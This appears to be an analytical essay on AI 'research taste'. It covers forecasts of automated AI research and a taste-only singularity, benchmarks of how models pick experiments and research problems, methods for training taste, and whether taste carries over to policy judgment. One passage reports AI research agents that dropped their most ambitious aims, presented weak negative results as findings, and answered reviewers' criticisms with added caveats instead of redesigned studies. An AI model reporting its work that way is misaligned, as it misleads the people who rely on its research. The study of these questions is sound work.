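Until now, forecasters have had to guess how fast AI taste improves. The AI Futures Model needs this rate relative to general capability, which Jaffe and Sherburn measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for AI models. They found that the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the index since GPT-5.2. Kokotajlo's August settings for the model imply a doubling about every 8 points. Replacing his value with theirs raises the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes successive doublings faster, from 51 to 88 per cent. It also moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

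The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent trend will continue and that taste improves as fast in frontier research, with its huge parallel experiments, as it does on one processor with a quick score. Before December 2025 the multiplier needed 15.7 points on the index to double, about half the speed that Kokotajlo's settings imply, so the older data would have made a taste-only singularity less likely. Whether TasteVal speeds up or slows down the forecast therefore depends on how much weight the last ten months get relative to the two and a half years before. The benchmark is also not a fully independent check on the model, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead helped design it.

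Jaffe and Sherburn also put their estimate into an economic model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI progress could sustain itself without more computing power. Cunningham's group had estimated that it could not, but had left taste for later work. With taste included, progress becomes self-sustaining across most of the range they consider plausible for the return to better researchers, if AI systems direct every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments use more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

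The most dramatic results depend on full research automation, which also requires skill at choosing problems, the half of research taste that TasteVal doesn't measure. For the AI Futures calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn had to assume that this skill improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. They note that if it improves more slowly, their results are upper bounds.

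## How well models choose research problems

Problem selection has no quick score like the ones in TasteVal, so researchers compare a model's choices with a stand-in for the right answer, such as what experts prefer, what a field goes on to publish or how quickly other papers cite a paper. Models do poorly on most of these tests, even though the best models now match or beat experts at choosing experiments. Either models lack the part of research taste needed to choose problems, or the stand-ins measure agreement with people rather than good choices.

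### Predicting which proposals researchers prefer

The TASTE benchmark tests whether a model can predict which of two research proposals a researcher scored higher. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals for AI safety projects, three in answer to each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question.

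When one researcher preferred a proposal, colleagues initially shared the preference 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Overall agreement with colleagues outside the pair did not improve (it was 49 per cent), but strong confidence became a better predictor of agreement. Outside colleagues agreed with strongly confident judgments 68 per cent of the time after the discussions, compared with 59 per cent before. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57 per cent, which suggests that the discussions added something. The figures for confident judgments come from fewer than 80 comparisons each, so luck may explain part of the difference.

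The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher scored at least two points apart. It also limits how often one proposal can appear, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77 per cent of the time.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' recorded preferences 60 per cent of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5 at 51 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 48. Because there were so few pairs, Baig and colleagues put the margin of error at about ten points per model, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 scored 17 points below the researchers. That gap is probably real, but a rough calculation puts it anywhere between 4 and 30 points. Leaving out the four proposals that appear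 most often reduces it to 8 points on 52 pairs, which chance could easily produce. One researcher supplied about 40 per cent of the recorded preferences, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste.

Some of the models' errors have little to do with taste. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, although their instructions told them to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 such pairs. Other errors look more like a difference in taste. Models mostly preferred the proposal they considered more important, whereas the researchers' choices followed the models' own novelty ratings more closely. The models could often tell which idea was newer but gave this little weight.

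A reader of the forum version of Baig and colleagues' study worked out that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. The reader doubted that the researchers or the model could form a considered opinion that way. Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it could think for longer, but it was the only model to improve consistently.

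### When experts disagree

Disagreement between experts limits what any such test can reveal. Suppose one proposal in every pair is better, and each researcher independently picks it with the same probability. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 77 per cent agreement implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that always picked the better proposal would therefore score about 87 per cent. At the original 53 per cent agreement, each researcher would be right about 62 per cent of the time, and a perfect model would score the same, little better than Fable 5 does now. If the researchers shared a mistaken view, they would agree more often and still be wrong.

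More time would remove only some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing about earlier work. Another 44 per cent came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Experiments could settle many of the differences in expectations, but not how much weight novelty should get.

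Low agreement among researchers can also make models look better than they are. In another comparison, researchers preferred AI-written proposals to human ones about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time, so their choices may have been mostly noise rather than evidence of parity. AI-written proposals did less well in a real competition. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two, picked from 40, in a selection round for Anthropic's research fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last, though none of the selectors noticed that an AI system had written them.

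Researchers don't always agree with themselves either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 57 scientists repeatedly rated one unchanged research idea alongside AI-written ones. Their overall score for that idea rose by 0.61 points on a ten-point scale between two waves of ratings. The importance they attached to originality, feasibility and clarity stayed the same, so they applied stable criteria inconsistently.

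Reviewers also disagree about finished papers. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Opinions of an idea can also change once somebody carries it out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites research in which experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers put the ideas into practice.

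### Matching what a field publishes next

Published papers offer a proxy for good problem choice that doesn't depend on a panel of raters. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026. They measured overlap in citations by how much the proposals and papers drew on the same earlier work. To measure overlap in ideas, they had a language model compare summaries on five elements, including the problem, motivation and approach, and gave rarer matches more weight.

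Researchers in the same area rarely have the same idea, so Zhong and colleagues also measured how well the 2026 papers matched each other and used this as the human level. The agents reached about 26 per cent of that level on citations and 18 per cent on ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap.

Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100, compared with an average of 38.5 for all the models and 49.5 for the human papers. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26 per cent of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14 per cent. Matching human ideas is therefore a poor measure of quality, at least among these six, none of which was a leading model.

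Judging proposals by whether they match a human paper also counts a good idea that nobody has had yet as a miss. To see whether the agents had found such ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing which came from AI. Overall, the proposals scored 11 points below the papers, whether or not they matched a human paper. But on expected success, unmatched proposals scored 26 points lower than the papers, and matched proposals scored 15 points lower. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

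The reviews support that conclusion only weakly. Reviewers guessed that 86 per cent of the AI proposals and 39 per cent of the papers came from AI, so the blinding worked badly. The papers also had an advantage on expected success, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked. Among the AI proposals, those with a match scored 54 on expected success and those without scored 47. With 48 proposals in each group, luck could explain much of the difference.

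Zhong and colleagues think agents know roughly what to work on but struggle to turn a problem into a concrete approach. In one area, agents that could see each other's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, but only about half of the combinations of the two. Other results fit this explanation less well. Llama 4 Scout reached about a third of the human level on both problems and approaches. In research on automated science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched only 2 to 3 per cent of the problems in the human papers, while the human papers matched each other on 19 per cent.

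*TastyBench* ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on training language models to reason, by how fast they gathered citations. Models from late 2025 then compared the papers' ideas in pairs. The models were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, even when told that only citations mattered. Citations also reflect an author's prestige and access to computing power, and the 38 papers include no failed projects. *TastyBench* has no human baseline, so people might do just as badly.

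### Choosing among their own ideas

Kanke tested how well agents choose experiments by running the ones they ranked last as well as the ones they ranked first. Each of six models read seven new papers on language processing, once alone and once as a team, and proposed five *minimum viable experiments* per paper. A minimum viable experiment is a small, inexpensive test of whether a direction deserves more investment. The agents predicted the outcomes and ranked their five proposals. Other AI agents then ran the experiments, with at most 45 minutes of computing on one processor per experiment, and three AI models judged the results.

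Of 415 experiments, the AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would have thought of. Two thirds of all the experiments that ran extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and 5 per cent opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began by checking the same argument in the same way. Such repetition wastes effort in a parallel search.

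The agents were worse at choosing among their proposals than at producing them. An agent's first choice matched the judges' top choice 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well, because agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in that order. Kanke found that the AI judges also ranked obvious experiments higher, so they may have missed good choices that a human expert would have recognised. The study has no human baseline.

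Poor ranking matters little at this scale, because an agent working alone proposed and ran five experiments for about $15, so a lab could run them all. The lab would still have to decide which one deserved a larger study, and a mistake there would cost far more. Companies seem to have left such decisions to people. Kanke cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

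Models sometimes consistently prefer different research directions from those favoured by researchers who know the work. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models chose the next direction for an existing project. Some choices changed with the order of the options, which suggests the models had no real preference in those cases. But models also repeatedly favoured directions other than the one the project's authors had recommended. That recommendation is only an opinion about future work, so consistent disagreement could mean that the model judged poorly or that the authors undervalued an idea.

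### Good designs and weaker questions

SnyderBench measures the quality of a research question separately from the quality of the study meant to answer it. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. AI systems and doctoral students in political science compared the proposals with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

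Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten him on design. The newer models look for natural experiments, in which events outside the researcher's control create comparable groups. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could also draw on methods that became common after he wrote them.

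The graders mostly still rated the models' questions as less valuable than Snyder's. Hall and Myers suggest that models may not yet understand what makes a political question important, or that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in such a fuzzy field. The human graders did not consistently agree about quality. Hall and Myers also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. That is hard to reconcile with blind grading, unless the graders could recognise the human proposals.

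An agent given a good research question may still fail to answer it. Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and further credits for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

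The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. They tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the studies. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

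Kirgis and colleagues knew they were grading AI work and may have preferred their own methods, and two papers are a small sample. But the AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, so bias is unlikely to explain the low marks. The result is most informative when compared with TasteVal, where the same model used experiment compute almost as efficiently as the best expert, but with a metric the researchers had supplied. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to start again, and they did both badly. People had already chosen the problems, so the agents failed at a skill between experimental taste and problem selection.

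### Poor judgment or a biased test

If the tests measure an ability that improves with general progress, stronger models should tend to score higher, as they do at choosing experiments. General ability should matter less if scores mostly reflect agreement with a particular group of people.

| Test | What stands in for a good choice | Do stronger models score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, on choosing experiments | Score on hidden data | Yes, much higher |
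| Hall and Myers, on study designs | Graders' opinions | Yes, especially since January 2026 |
| Kanke, on proposing experiments | AI judges' opinions of the results | Yes; about three worthwhile experiments in five, against one for the smaller models |
| Baig and colleagues | Safety researchers' preferences | No clear pattern |
| Zhong and colleagues, on ideas | Papers published the following year | No; the oldest model did best |
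| *TastyBench* | Speed of gathering citations | No; all did about equally badly |

The last three rows suggest that biased or noisy stand-ins explain part of the gap. Opus 5 outperformed the best experts on TasteVal but scored 51 per cent on TASTE, below the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at 56. Haiku probably doesn't have better research judgment. A model could also score badly on any of these three tests by preferring good projects that the researchers or the field had overlooked.

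But unconventional taste can't explain all of these results. On TASTE, some models' stated probabilities shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places, which no coherent taste would produce. Models that were more sensitive to the order also tended to score lower. In Kanke's study, which didn't use a human community as its standard, the agents' rankings were still no better than the order in which they had written the experiments. Models are therefore probably weaker at choosing problems than at choosing experiments, though the tests don't show by how much.

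TASTE scores show no clear rise among models released between October 2025 and July 2026, but the ten-point margin of error could hide a moderate one. The scores therefore can't confirm Jaffe and Sherburn's assumption that problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste.

A better test would track the results of a model's choices. Kanke proposes giving an agent a fixed research budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it revise the plan after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. A lab could run such a test within weeks if the experiments took 45 minutes each, but a test of research programmes would take years, and the models would be long out of date by the time the results came in.

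## Whether taste can be trained

The argument's second premise is that taste is hard to verify, so any method that gives it to AI systems would also give them other hard-to-verify skills, such as judgment about policy. This holds only if developers can't train taste as they train coding, by scoring many attempts. If they can, they could improve AI research without improving skills they can't score. So the premise depends on which signals developers can train on and how much of taste each signal covers.

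### When intuition is reliable

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in expert judgment, and Gary Klein for studying experts who judge well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain clues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice to learn them. Experienced fire commanders can sense that a building is about to collapse because there are early signs and they have seen many fires. Political experts, by contrast, forecast distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the complexity of history, which more practice wouldn't overcome.

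A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker counts as regular because skilled players win more over many hands, though they lose plenty of them. AI research seems to be similar. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests AI models on many research tasks, describes how a creative idea can fail despite good implementation while a simpler one happens to work. Even so, ratings of the models' research quality had a correlation of 0.89 with their scores.

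Luck matters less when there are many results to learn from. Suppose a lab wants to know which of two kinds of experiment is more useful, and a single comparison favours the better kind 60 per cent of the time. The majority will favour the better kind 68 per cent of the time after five comparisons and 98 per cent of the time after 101. A lab can make 101 comparisons with small models in days, but it may get only five with its largest ones.

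The second premise treats all hard-to-verify skills alike, but they can fail different conditions. Large training runs may be quite regular but too rare to learn from. Advice to governments may fail both conditions. AI systems can make up for a shortage of practice more easily than people can, because thousands of copies can pool their results, but pooling cannot make an irregular environment regular.

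Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein call environments where people tend to learn the wrong lesson "wicked". Their example is a doctor who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. Research has a milder version of this problem, because a direction that a famous lab chooses attracts people and money and may succeed partly for that reason.

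Kahneman and Klein also think most experts have reliable intuitions about some parts of their job and not others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Research taste could likewise be reliable for choosing the next experiment but unreliable for choosing the next research programme.

### Training on results

The results of past experiments are the most direct training signal for taste. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing, where one idea in each pair had scored higher than the other on the same benchmark. They removed the results from the descriptions and trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to pick the winner. A pick counted as correct only if the model chose the winner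 in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on one particular task, raised the model's accuracy from 20 to 77 per cent. GPT-5, a much larger model without this extra training, picked correctly 61 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on recorded outcomes therefore improved a judgment that researchers usually describe as intuition.

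The skill transferred only partly. On more recent ideas from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained model scored 46 per cent, the same as GPT-5, and the best variant scored 49. The new pairs were probably harder, since GPT-5's score fell by 15 points, but the trained model's fell by 31. On another research group's test, the best variant scored 67 per cent, compared with 51 for an older OpenAI model that could look up related papers.

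The models partly learned a shortcut, as most of the trained versions favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. The variant that transferred best often gave superficial reasons for its choices, such as calling one idea "more recent" even when the descriptions contained no dates. If a model can predict research results this well without giving good reasons, the training probably hasn't taught it much that would help it advise a government. Mule and colleagues didn't test whether the model's picks would speed up an actual project.

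*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice in a working research agent. The agent had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model compared them in a knock-out tournament to decide which one to run. The tournament raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result, and to 0.729 when the language model could first run five-minute pilot experiments. An idealised agent that ran all 15 candidates at every step, but counted the running time of only one against its limit, scored 0.748. The tournament with pilots therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the idealised agent's gain.

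Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours, a compute multiplier of roughly 1.6. But on a randomly chosen task, a guided run beat an unguided one only about 59 per cent of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50 per cent.

Foster and colleagues did not train the models that made the choices, but every run leaves a record of candidate programs and their scores that could be used as training data. They took 1,000 pairs from earlier runs and tested how often a model could pick the better candidate. Three leading models got between 65 and 67 per cent right by reading the code and the earlier results, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69. With a five-minute pilot, accuracy was 79 per cent, and with a four-hour pilot it was 84. The five-minute pilot helped more than combining the models' reasoning, so much of the taste needed here depends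 on feedback that arrives within minutes.

However, a model trained on these records could learn the old agent's habits as if they were facts about research. Foster and colleagues counted a candidate as good if it, or anything the agent later built on it, scored well. The agent had spent more time building on candidates that did well at first, which gave them more chances to be counted as good.

### Training on opinions

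When no quick experiment can settle a question, developers can train on people's opinions. They often use a reward model, which learns to predict how people would rate something and then scores new examples automatically.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-written hypotheses about the questions in their own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Existing AI judges predicted the ratings poorly, with no correlation above 0.35. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the ratings. Its biology and social-science versions, when shown two hypotheses, picked the one a scientist had rated higher 62 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the field and on whether they were judging novelty, feasibility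 or truth.

Bao and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27 per cent over the strongest alternatives, which were existing reward models and a research system built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The result therefore gives little indication of how the model compares with the leading models of 2026. They also point out that peer reviewers agree on which of two papers is better only 61 per cent of the time. But the reviewers were judging whole papers by other people, so the two figures are hard to compare.

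Scientists were also more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Some of this may reflect what they had learned from working on these questions, but a model trained on their ratings would also learn their caution. The safety researchers in the TASTE benchmark seemed to lean towards novelty instead, so the taste a reward model learns depends on who rates the ideas.

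A reward model can also learn the taste of one person. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written research ideas. A model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted that researcher's preferences between new ideas 77 per cent of the time, and a model trained on the second's did so 80 per cent of the time. Models trained on ratings from other AI systems were right 46 to 67 per cent of the time. Most of the learned taste was shared, since a model trained on either researcher's ratings predicted the other's preferences about 75 per cent of the time.

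Gu and colleagues then used the reward models to train small models to write ideas. The two researchers preferred these ideas to those of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 60 comparisons, a margin that could be luck. Nobody tested the ideas in experiments, so the researchers' preferences are the only evidence that the ideas were better.

A model trained on people's judgments can be more accurate than those people. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. The psychologist who ran it built a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A formula applies people's own rules without their day-to-day inconsistency. A reward model could similarly remove random error from researchers' ratings, but it would keep any error that the researchers shared.

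Citations reflect researchers' collective opinion, and developers can collect them without a survey. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of papers to predict which one received more citations, and a second model trained to write ideas that the first one scores highly. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also uses citations as a reward, adjusted for the year of publication. A model can learn something about problem selection from citations, which it can't from short experiments. But citations take years to accumulate. They could also become misleading, because if many labs used the same model to choose directions, their papers would cite one another and make the model seem right.

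Weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, is meant for tasks that people can't score well. If it worked for research taste, that would be good evidence for the second premise. So far there is little evidence that it does. Anthropic tried one idea from Wen and colleagues' agents on a production model, and it made no measurable difference.

### Training on abandoned attempts

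Researchers learn a lot from ideas that didn't work but seldom publish them. A model that learns about research from papers will therefore mostly see experiments that succeeded. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that this distorts models' judgment about which directions are viable. In a related finding, all the models that Bao and colleagues tested proposed hypotheses of "no effect" less often than scientists do.

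Chemists have measured how much this bias can matter. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes research in which a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the results of chemical reactions. The correlation fell to 0.49 when the researchers skewed the training data towards successes, as the published literature is skewed. A few thousand varied examples, including failures, improved the predictions substantially.

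A project's code history preserves some of its failures. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the histories of 599 machine-learning papers in Git, a program that stores every saved version of a project's code. The study extracted 13,271 decisions, such as trying a new method or adding an experiment. The researchers who made these decisions later abandoned or replaced nearly a quarter of them.

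Gong and colleagues had an AI model turn 19 of these histories into written advice. Another model then used the advice to suggest the next decision in 134 other projects, given only the first one to three decisions of each. AI judges scored each suggestion from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched what the researchers did next. The average was 1.33 without advice and 1.62 with it. Advice drawn from the finished papers didn't help, and neither did advice drawn from histories with the decisions scrambled, which averaged 1.35. The order in which researchers try things seems to contain information that papers leave out.

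However, this score rewards a model for matching what the researchers did, even when they made a mistake, and penalizes it for suggesting a better experiment. The histories also leave out any option that a researcher considered but never coded. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) warns that lab notebooks and code histories often omit alternatives or justify decisions after the fact.

AI agents can keep fuller records than people do, because they can log every attempt. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, had one agent turn failed attempts into short records that other agents read before choosing an experiment. On problems in mathematical physics, agents with the records solved new tasks that agents without them couldn't, and used fewer tokens. Training on failures can work too, although the evidence comes from routine computer tasks, not research.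 In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a mid-sized model completed 16 per cent of its tasks after training on 2,500 failed runs by one AI system, and 21 per cent after training on 8,100 successful runs by the same system. A smaller model learned almost nothing from the failed runs.

An AI company that runs thousands of agents will therefore produce training data for experimental taste as a by-product, but it would have no similar supply of failed treaties or laws to train on.

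### Prediction or exploration

Greenblatt thinks training AI systems to have very good research taste might be somewhat tricky but doesn't look that hard. Developers could train them to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, which is far more practice than a person could get. This would turn much of taste into a forecasting task with clear answers. The systems could then use their predictions to skip experiments whose results they already knew and run the ones they would learn most from.

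The evidence gives this plan some support. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' predictions of experimental results were improving slowly, but that trend across models doesn't show how much training on this task could help. Mule and colleagues got a large improvement by training a small model on about 10,000 examples. Foster and colleagues found that models were unreliable at forecasting exact scores, so they had the models only rank candidates, which is enough for choosing what to run next.

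The forum reader who objected to the AI Futures Model's treatment of taste is less optimistic. He sees research as exploration and taste as a feel, learned from experience, for which experiments will be informative. Some habits of good exploration, such as looking for the test that would separate two explanations, transfer between fields. But much of taste is specific to a field, so even excellent researchers usually need time in a new one before they contribute much.

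Taste also loses value as research moves on. A researcher who learned which training tricks work on small models in 2020 may have poor instincts about the models of 2026. An AI system that absorbed every textbook, project log and expert interview would get a one-off gain of unknown size, which would then shrink.

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 experiments a year, and each year half of its past experiments stop being a useful guide. Its stock of useful experience settles at 20,000 experiments. If AI systems then make research twice as fast on the same hardware, with the same number of experiments, three quarters of the stock goes out of date each year and it settles at about 13,300. Unless experiment compute also grows, or the lab learns more from each experiment, the lab loses some of the taste that made the faster progress possible.

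Nobody knows how quickly taste goes stale. Mule and colleagues saw scores drop on recent ideas from other fields, which is consistent with taste going stale, but those ideas differed in subject as well as date. Bao and colleagues found that models trained on a single field did only slightly better than one trained on all the fields. This suggests that scientists in different fields share much of their taste in hypotheses, though it doesn't show whether that taste is right.

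If taste goes out of date quickly, it will be harder to train for choosing problems than for choosing experiments. When experiments give fast feedback, a lab can keep retraining its models on last week's results. Feedback on a research programme may take two years, and if AI systems have sped up the field in the meantime, it could be out of date when it arrives. Faster research would then make good problem selection harder to learn.

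### Two routes to taste

Developers can therefore improve experimental taste using results that arrive quickly, without a general method for training hard-to-verify skills. Measurements so far fit this view. Models improved rapidly on TasteVal, which scores every solution, but showed no clear rise on TASTE, which depends on researchers' opinions. General progress combined with a noisy test could produce the same pattern, so the evidence is only suggestive. But for the part of AI R&D that consists of choosing and interpreting small experiments, the second premise looks weak. Research automation could advance a lot this way while models' judgment on other matters improved slowly.

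Full automation also requires AI systems to choose problems and make decisions about very large experiments. If fast results can't teach these skills, developers will have to rely on opinions, citations or something like weak-to-strong supervision. The second premise is stronger here, because these methods aren't specific to research. A company that can train a model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses can train another on diplomats' ratings of negotiating plans. But both models would learn what their raters prefer, and experts' preferences may be a worse guide in diplomacy, where they have less chance to develop reliable intuitions.

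Fast results might also teach problem selection indirectly. A model trained on many small experiments might become good at judging larger ones, and then whole research directions, or it could choose between directions by running small pilots of each. Greenblatt expects most such skill to transfer. Mule and colleagues' results suggest that transfer can be weak even between neighbouring fields, but they trained a small model on one kind of comparison. A more direct test would train a model only on fast results and then check whether it allocated a research budget better over several months. If it did, an AI company could automate all of AI R&D with a method that would not help train a policy adviser, and the link between research taste and strategic judgment would depend entirely on the third premise.

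## Whether research taste carries over to judgment outside research

If developers can train taste on fast results, the argument depends on its third premise, that an AI system with research taste will also have good strategic judgment. For that premise to hold, taste itself has to lead to good judgment. AI systems could be good at both research and policy for some other reason, and this can look much the same from outside.

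### Shared skill, shared method or shared timing

Research taste and strategic judgment might be one skill applied to different material. Someone who had it would only need to learn the facts of a new field to judge well there. If so, training a model to choose experiments would also improve its advice on treaties, even if the training never mentioned treaties.

Research taste and judgment outside research might instead be different skills that developers can teach by the same method. A school can teach French and German with the same kind of lessons, but pupils who take only French don't learn German. This link belongs to the second premise, and the shared method won't improve judgment outside research until somebody collects training material for it and does the training.

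Research taste and judgment outside research might also improve together only because developers work on both at once. A company that sells one model to programmers, lawyers and consultants has reason to train it for all of them. If that is the only link, judgment outside research could fall behind once the company put most of its effort into research.

| Link | What it predicts | What would count against it |
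|---|---|---|
| Shared skill | Training on research decisions alone improves policy decisions | Policy decisions get no better after such training |
| Shared method | A method that teaches taste also teaches judgment, once someone collects suitable examples | A serious attempt with good examples fails |
| Shared timing | The skills improve together while developers work on both, and separate when developers favour one | The skills stay together even when developers favour one |

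The third premise requires that research and judgment outside research draw on a shared skill. A correlation between research ability and judgment across AI models can't establish this, because each of the three links would produce that correlation.

### Dropping an experiment and delaying a technology

A researcher has spent six weeks trying to develop a new way to shrink language models without making them less accurate. Four of her six versions lost accuracy, and the other two improved by no more than chance would explain. She must decide whether to give up on the method. An adviser must tell a transport minister whether to delay driverless lorries by two years. In trials abroad, the lorries had fewer accidents than human drivers, but the manufacturers ran the trials, mostly on dry motorways.

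The researcher and the adviser both have to choose under uncertainty and weigh weak evidence. The researcher should ask whether a bug explains her failures, just as the adviser should ask whether easy roads explain the good safety record. Both should decide in advance what would change their minds, since people find it hard to abandon a plan they have worked on. A researcher who checks document length when a training run on sorted data looks good might also be quick to notice that the safety record comes from driving on dry motorways.

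The researcher has advantages that the adviser lacks. She can spend another day on a test that her method should pass if it works at all. Her models won't react to her decision, and if she gives up too early, she can return to the idea next month. Her colleagues agree on what counts as success. The adviser has to consider whether manufacturers will move abroad and whether other countries will take the lead. Lorry drivers and road-safety campaigners may accept the same forecasts and still want opposite things, because they weigh jobs and lives differently. The minister decides once, and nobody will see what the other choice would have led to.

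Research skill could still help the adviser. She might suggest allowing the lorries on a few motorways and comparing accidents there with those on similar roads. That would answer part of the question, but she wouldn't learn how foreign competitors would respond to a delay or how to weigh jobs against lives.

Researchers who test AI models on such decisions face the same difficulty with values. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models played a national leader deciding whether to start a war. The researchers varied the chance of success, domestic support, the numbers of civilian and military victims, and the economic cost. They could use the 12,800 answers to estimate how much weight each model gave each factor, but not to determine whether those weights were right.

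A test can still reveal that a model's advice is unstable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compared nine models in four languages and reports that asking in Japanese can make a model less likely to recommend a nuclear strike. Advice that depends on the language of the question is unreliable, whatever the model's values. Models that judged research proposals also changed their answers when the proposals switched order, so this instability affects research taste as well as strategic judgment.

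### What people take with them to a new field

Experienced mentors in AI research sometimes say that good judgment is a fairly general skill, but also that taste often transfers poorly from other fields. Both can be true. Within a project, getting better at one kind of decision tends to help with the others, because they draw on the same knowledge and habits. But a physicist who moves into AI has to learn much of taste afresh, and some habits from physics may get in the way. If taste transfers this poorly between neighbouring sciences, it would probably transfer even less well to diplomacy.

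Psychologists who study the transfer of learning have generally found that practice helps people with similar tasks and does much less for tasks that resemble the original only in an abstract way. Chess masters, for example, remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are in random positions.

Yet the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The two findings are compatible because choosing able people is different from training them. A foreign ministry that recruited brilliant physicists would probably get some good diplomats, but sending its existing diplomats on a physics course wouldn't make them better at their jobs.

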